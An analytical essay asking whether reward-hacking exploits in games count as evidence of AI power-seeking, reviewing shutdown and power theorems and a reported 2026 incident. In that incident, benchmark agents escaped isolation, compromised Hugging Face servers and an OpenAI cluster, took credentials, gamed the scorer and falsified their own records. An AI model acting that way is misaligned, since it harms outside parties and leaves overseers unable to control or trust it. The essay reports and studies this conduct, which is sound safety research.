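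The premise about direct reward also needs qualifying, because steering towards the lagoon earns nothing until the boat hits the first target. The boat passes through some states only to reach later rewards, as does any agent that learns to look more than one step ahead. The lagoon still doesn't count as power, because it is useful only for hitting targets. The key in *Montezuma's Revenge* comes closer to counting, since a player could use it to collect gems, finish the level or explore.

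How long survival and resources remain useful to an agent also matters. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) discusses Stuart Russell's remark that you can't fetch coffee if you're dead. A robot that only fetches coffee needs to survive only until it delivers the coffee, whereas a policy with broader goals would have uses for survival and resources on a much larger scale. The boat's task was limited like the robot's, since it ended with the episode.

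The second premise is true by definition for pure exploits, so the question is which cases are pure. Box surfing and Ofria's digital organisms are not, so the argument doesn't apply to them. But even in those cases, a gain in power doesn't prove that the agent sought it. The seekers that surfed on boxes earned points as soon as they saw a hider, so the scoring explains their behaviour without assuming any wider interest in access.

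### Evidence against power-seeking

The conclusion that pure exploits do not show power-seeking is weaker than the claim that they are evidence against it. An observation counts against a hypothesis only if it was less likely to occur when the hypothesis is true. Let p be the initial probability that an agent would seek power where it could, a the chance of the observation if it would, and b the chance if it would not. After the observation, the probability becomes

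pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

Suppose that p is 30 per cent, that a power-seeking agent would take an available route to power 80 per cent of the time, and that other agents would take that route only if it also raised their score. These figures are invented.

| Observation | Chance if the agent seeks power | Chance if it does not | Updated probability that it seeks power |
|---|---|---|---|
| An exploit where no route to power exists | 100% | 100% | 30% |
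| A route exists and the agent leaves it unused | 20% | 100% | 8% |
| The same, but only one power-seeker in ten would find the route | 92% | 100% | 28% |
| The agent uses a route that also raises its score | 80% | 80% | 30% |

If an environment offers no route to power, both kinds of agent behave alike, so the probability stays at 30 per cent however many exploits the agent finds there. One unused route lowers it to about 8 per cent, and a second in an independent environment would lower it to about 2 per cent. An unused route barely lowers the probability if the agent probably couldn't have found it, which is a serious limitation for simple networks trained on one game.

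The bottom row represents cases like box surfing. If the route earns points, an agent that responds only to the score takes it as often as one that seeks power. A route that earns none is more informative. If other agents would take such a route by accident 10 per cent of the time, its use would raise the probability that the agent seeks power from 30 to 77 per cent.

### Why closed games could hardly have revealed it

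CoastRunners belongs in or very near the top row. The policy could steer a boat but, as far as OpenAI's account shows, could not buy anything, copy itself, send a message or save something for the next episode. The Atari players could only move a joystick, and the evolved circuits could only turn an input voltage into an output voltage. Even if one of these systems had had a strong tendency to seek power, its recorded behaviour would probably have looked much the same.

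Training on the score also removes some of the evidence about an agent's aims. If an early version of the boat spent ten seconds of each race visiting places with many exits and earned fewer points as a result, the search would favour versions that skipped those visits. A finished agent would therefore rarely spend time on options that its training environment never rewarded, but that doesn't show how it would behave in an environment that rewarded them.

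A more revealing test would let an agent acquire a general-purpose tool before it learns what its next task is. Suppose the agent must give up 5 points to get the tool, which adds 20 points on half of the possible tasks. Acquiring it gains 5 points on average, so an agent that maximizes expected score should do so. Such an agent would be seeking power in the sense of the first premise without valuing power for its own sake. Theories of power-seeking are mainly about this kind of choice, which the agent in the lagoon did not face.

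### One process or an unsupported leap

Some researchers see harmless and dangerous exploits as products of the same process in different environments. In OpenAI's 2016 post, Clark and Amodei call the boat's behaviour "harmless and amusing in the context of a video game", but connect it to the general problem of imperfect proxies, which they think sometimes lead to dangerous actions. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, adds that large models operate in open-ended settings and can reason about how people evaluate them, so it treats reward hacking as more than a collection of local bugs. On this view, the process that found the boat extra points might also find ways to gain extra access on a computer network.

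In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) accepts that designers reward the wrong things and that agents exploit this, but he sees a gap in the argument that such misalignment leads to catastrophe. His examples of exploitation include the flipped Lego block and an agent that was supposed to keep tomatoes watered but put a bucket over its head, because its reward depended on how few dry tomatoes were visible. But an agent that valued green tea slightly too much would also be misaligned. Anyone who predicts catastrophe has to show that agents will care so much about the wrong things, or so little about people, that they will accept the disempowerment of humanity in pursuit of their aims.

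Thorstad distinguishes three claims that people often conflate when arguing about power: that power would help an agent achieve most goals, that many agents will pursue power, and that many will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. He is sure money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank to get it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare.

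He also thinks language models are less likely than simple agents to exploit a badly worded goal. He asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model could recognize the problem when somebody pointed to it, but it is much weaker evidence of what a model would do during a long task on which it is scored.

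The two sides disagree mainly about what the boat represents. One clear example is enough to support Clark and Amodei's point about proxies, and the boat is such an example. Claims about power need either evidence from environments where an agent can gain power or a theoretical argument that doesn't rely on examples.

### What the power theorems prove

The best-known theoretical argument is by Turner and colleagues. They compare states by POWER, a measure of the options each state leaves open, and count how often each is preferable when the rewards are rearranged among the states. If one state offers a copy of everything another offers, plus more, it has at least as much POWER under most arrangements. Under further conditions, moving towards it is also optimal more often. Shutdown leaves an agent only one state, so most arrangements favour avoiding shutdown.

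Thorstad objects that the result depends on how the modeller divides up the world. In the three-state model of the boat, with γ near 1, each state is equally likely to have the highest random reward, so finishing is best for one goal in three. If the finish line instead opens onto a harbour with ten berths, and the boat can move between the berths but can't leave the harbour, the model has twelve states. Ten of them are in the harbour, so finishing is best for 83 per cent of random goals.

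Thorstad's own version replaces shutdown with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can never leave, where it might count sheep. By the logic of the theorem, most reward functions would favour going there. If that prediction is sound, designers have an easy way to make agents harmless. But if a sophisticated agent would see little difference between the sheep-counting states, the number of states is a poor guide to its behaviour.

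Thorstad also objects to the swapped rewards themselves. Suppose an agent values shutdown at 3 and everything else at 2 or less. Most rearrangements of those values would make it avoid shutdown, but the agent acts on the values it has. Thorstad compares this to a person who would help an old lady across the street and never rob her. There are many more crimes than kindnesses available, but that doesn't mean the person could easily have become a criminal. How agents acquire their values matters, and the theorem doesn't model learning.

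Thorstad adds that the theorem is mainly about avoiding shutdown, whereas the disputed claim is that agents will try to disempower people. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense, but he finds little argument for this step. They limit their claims to optimal policies and leave learned policies for future work.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow uses decision theory to study an imagined superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are chosen at random. In a single choice between two acts, her desires are equally likely to favour either one, because every set of desires that favours one has a mirror image that favours the other. This is true even if one act would bring her money or technology.

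The result is different when an agent makes a sequence of choices. Suppose that Sia sees one of ten prizes each day and must either take it, which ends the game, or wait for the next. The first prize is her favourite in one case out of ten, so she waits in the other nine. Gallow therefore accepts that Sia is biased towards acts that allow more choices later. He also finds biases towards keeping her present desires and towards acts that leave less to chance.

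He doesn't find a general bias towards resources or survival. In one of his examples, Sia can stop safely, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if she survives, choose again. Random desires favour playing, although it may kill her, because it leads to more possible choices. He also points out that a world without people might offer fewer choices, since agents force decisions on one another. He concludes that these biases give at best weak support to the idea that superintelligence leads to catastrophe by default. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* also questions this idea, by asking what it means to "promote" a goal.

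Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, answers Gallow and earlier work by Thorstad with a partial defence. Under one of his definitions, an agent has more power in one position than in another if it can do everything from the first that it could do from the second, and more. Having the larger set of possibilities is never worse, whatever the agent's goal. This definition avoids the harbour problem because a boat on the track can still enter the harbour later, however many berths the harbour has.

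However, the definition seldom applies, since most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will do. A choice between two positions, with four possible outcomes, shows why. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In the second, it can raise any one outcome to a probability of one half, leaving the other three at one sixth each.

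| Agent | Chance of a good outcome if it can rule one out | Chance of a good outcome if it can boost one |
|---|---|---|
| Dislikes only one outcome | 1 | 5/6 |
| Likes only one outcome | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The easily pleased agent prefers to rule out the bad outcome, while the agent that is hard to please prefers to boost the good one, so neither position is more powerful for every purpose. Tarsney thinks power predicts behaviour better when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, which would suit almost any goal. Power may predict little in a world of many competing agents, where seeking it is risky and uses up resources.

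### From optimal agents to trained ones

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) consider only goals that fit an agent's behaviour in training, which they call the training-compatible goal set, because training does not pick goals at random from all imaginable ones. Krakovna also contributed to the literature on exploits, where she led the work on *Specification gaming*.

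In the game CoinRun, the coin is always at the end of the level during training, so an agent whose goal is the coin behaves the same as one whose goal is the end of the level. When testers put the coin somewhere else, the trained agent ignored it and ran to the end. Similarly, the boat's circling is compatible with a goal of collecting points, hitting those three targets or staying in that lagoon, since all three would produce the same training score.

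Krakovna and Kramar then put the agent in a new situation where it can shut down or carry on. The rewards it would assign to states it has never visited do not affect its behaviour in training, so swapping them produces another training-compatible goal. Suppose shutdown is worth 10 and the agent could instead stay in one of three rooms worth 1, 2 and 3 per step. With a discount factor of 0.5, staying in a room forever is worth twice the room's reward per step, so the best room is worth 6 and the agent prefers shutdown. Swapping the 10 with any room's reward makes that room worth 20, so the agent avoids shutdown.

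Each goal that makes shutdown the better option therefore has three counterparts that make carrying on better. With n such rooms, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals lead the agent to carry on, which is 75 per cent for three rooms and 90 per cent for nine. More states meet the conditions as the discount factor approaches 1.

Krakovna and Kramar list the strong assumptions that the proof needs. The agent must learn a goal during training, and training must in effect pick that goal at random from those compatible with it. The agent must also be unable to return from the new situation to anything it saw in training. Thorstad's objection to rearranged values applies directly to the assumption of random choice. If training tends to produce goals that resemble the designer's, the share of compatible goals that oppose shutdown is a poor estimate of the probability that the agent will oppose it.

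*The Veto Variable* (2026) relies on the power theorems but describes them as an analytic result, not an experimental one. It also notes that Turner himself has argued that trained policies do not optimize reward, which is a reason to be cautious about any inference from optimal policies to trained ones. It is still an open question whether an agent like the boat had any goal in the required sense.

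### What an exploit teaches

A harmless exploit could still matter if learning it changes what an agent does elsewhere. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* reports that recent experiments suggest reward hacking is "highly generalizable". The boat's policy was trained for one game, so the exploit had little opportunity to affect other tasks. A language model uses the same network for many tasks, so a behavior that training rewards in one may appear in others.

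OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent in the company's own training that had to recreate a software package. The agent gained access to the original, copied it into its answer and received a high reward. During a training run that contributed to the same model, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and evaluation code, inspected system settings and tested the limits of their tools. The training reinforced this behaviour.

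OpenAI thinks this may have made the model more likely to use similar techniques in later evaluations. This is plausible, but the post doesn't describe an otherwise identical run without the rewarded cheating, so the rise could be partly due to a more capable model finding more things to try.

### The Hugging Face incident

The later evaluations took place in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a given software weakness and retrieve a short piece of data, called a flag, as proof. The agents were supposed to work in isolation and without internet access, but many broke both restrictions. According to OpenAI, they ran code on dozens of servers belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and gained full control of one. They also obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging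 platform. Separately, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

Three investigators from METR, an evaluation organization, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI examining the incident. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used an unauthorized message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

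Many of the agents had impossible tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22 per cent), but these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board. The agents soon worked out the flags without exploiting the intended weakness, but they believed the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained the flags.

METR infers that the attack was mainly an attempt to find out how the scorer worked rather than to steal the answers. Earlier, in July, Fortune (2026) had reported that the models were looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets. It also quoted a Hugging Face employee who thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was mapping out what it could do. The accounts agree that the agents were trying to pass an evaluation. The agents were also wrong about the scorer, since OpenAI's version did not check how an agent obtained its flag. OpenAI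 says the effort did not improve the score.

Unlike the boat, which gained only points from its exploit, these agents gained a great deal of power and no points. A new player with a different goal could have used the credentials and the control of servers to copy data, disrupt a service or run other programs. The agents also gained influence over one another, as some assigned work and others carried it out. When one agent's run ended, others could continue from what it had left on the board.

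The argument about pure exploits doesn't apply here, because this was not a pure exploit. Many of the agents sought access because they expected it to be useful later. That meets the first premise's definition of power-seeking if the expected uses were broad enough. For most agents, the use seems to have been narrow, namely passing ExploitGym. But OpenAI reports that some stopped reasoning about their own tasks and pursued access, information and credentials that might help the group. One noted that helping another agent would not benefit its own task but might give the group a more general method. These agents came closest to seeking power as such, though OpenAI doesn't say how many there were.

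The evidence about motive comes largely from the agents' written reasoning, which is imperfect but more than anyone had for the boat. METR had about 1,300 transcripts, so many and so long that the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them, which they describe as often unreliable. Some of the agents under investigation had also worked on falsifying their own records, and METR found small falsifications in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated.

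The incident weakens Thorstad's argument from the moral understanding of language models. One agent carried on after another agent posted a go-ahead and a six-minute deadline, even though it had recognized that it should not harm real systems without permission. Other agents refused, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data. OpenAI later found that the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT could reduce its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure on ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. So the behaviour depended strongly on the set-up as well as on the model.

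Thorstad's larger claim, that nobody has shown agents will pursue power to the point of catastrophe, still stands. The agents caused serious breaches, but nothing in either report suggests that they aimed at lasting control over people. The view that the same process is at work in different environments now has better support, because agents searching for a passing score gained real access when the environment allowed it. One of the investigators, giving a personal view in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls the incident a major warning shot.

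The incident is only weak evidence that the agents valued power for its own sake, because agents that cared only about passing would also have wanted the access, given what they believed about the scorer. It is much stronger evidence that agents trained to score well will acquire power when they expect it to help.
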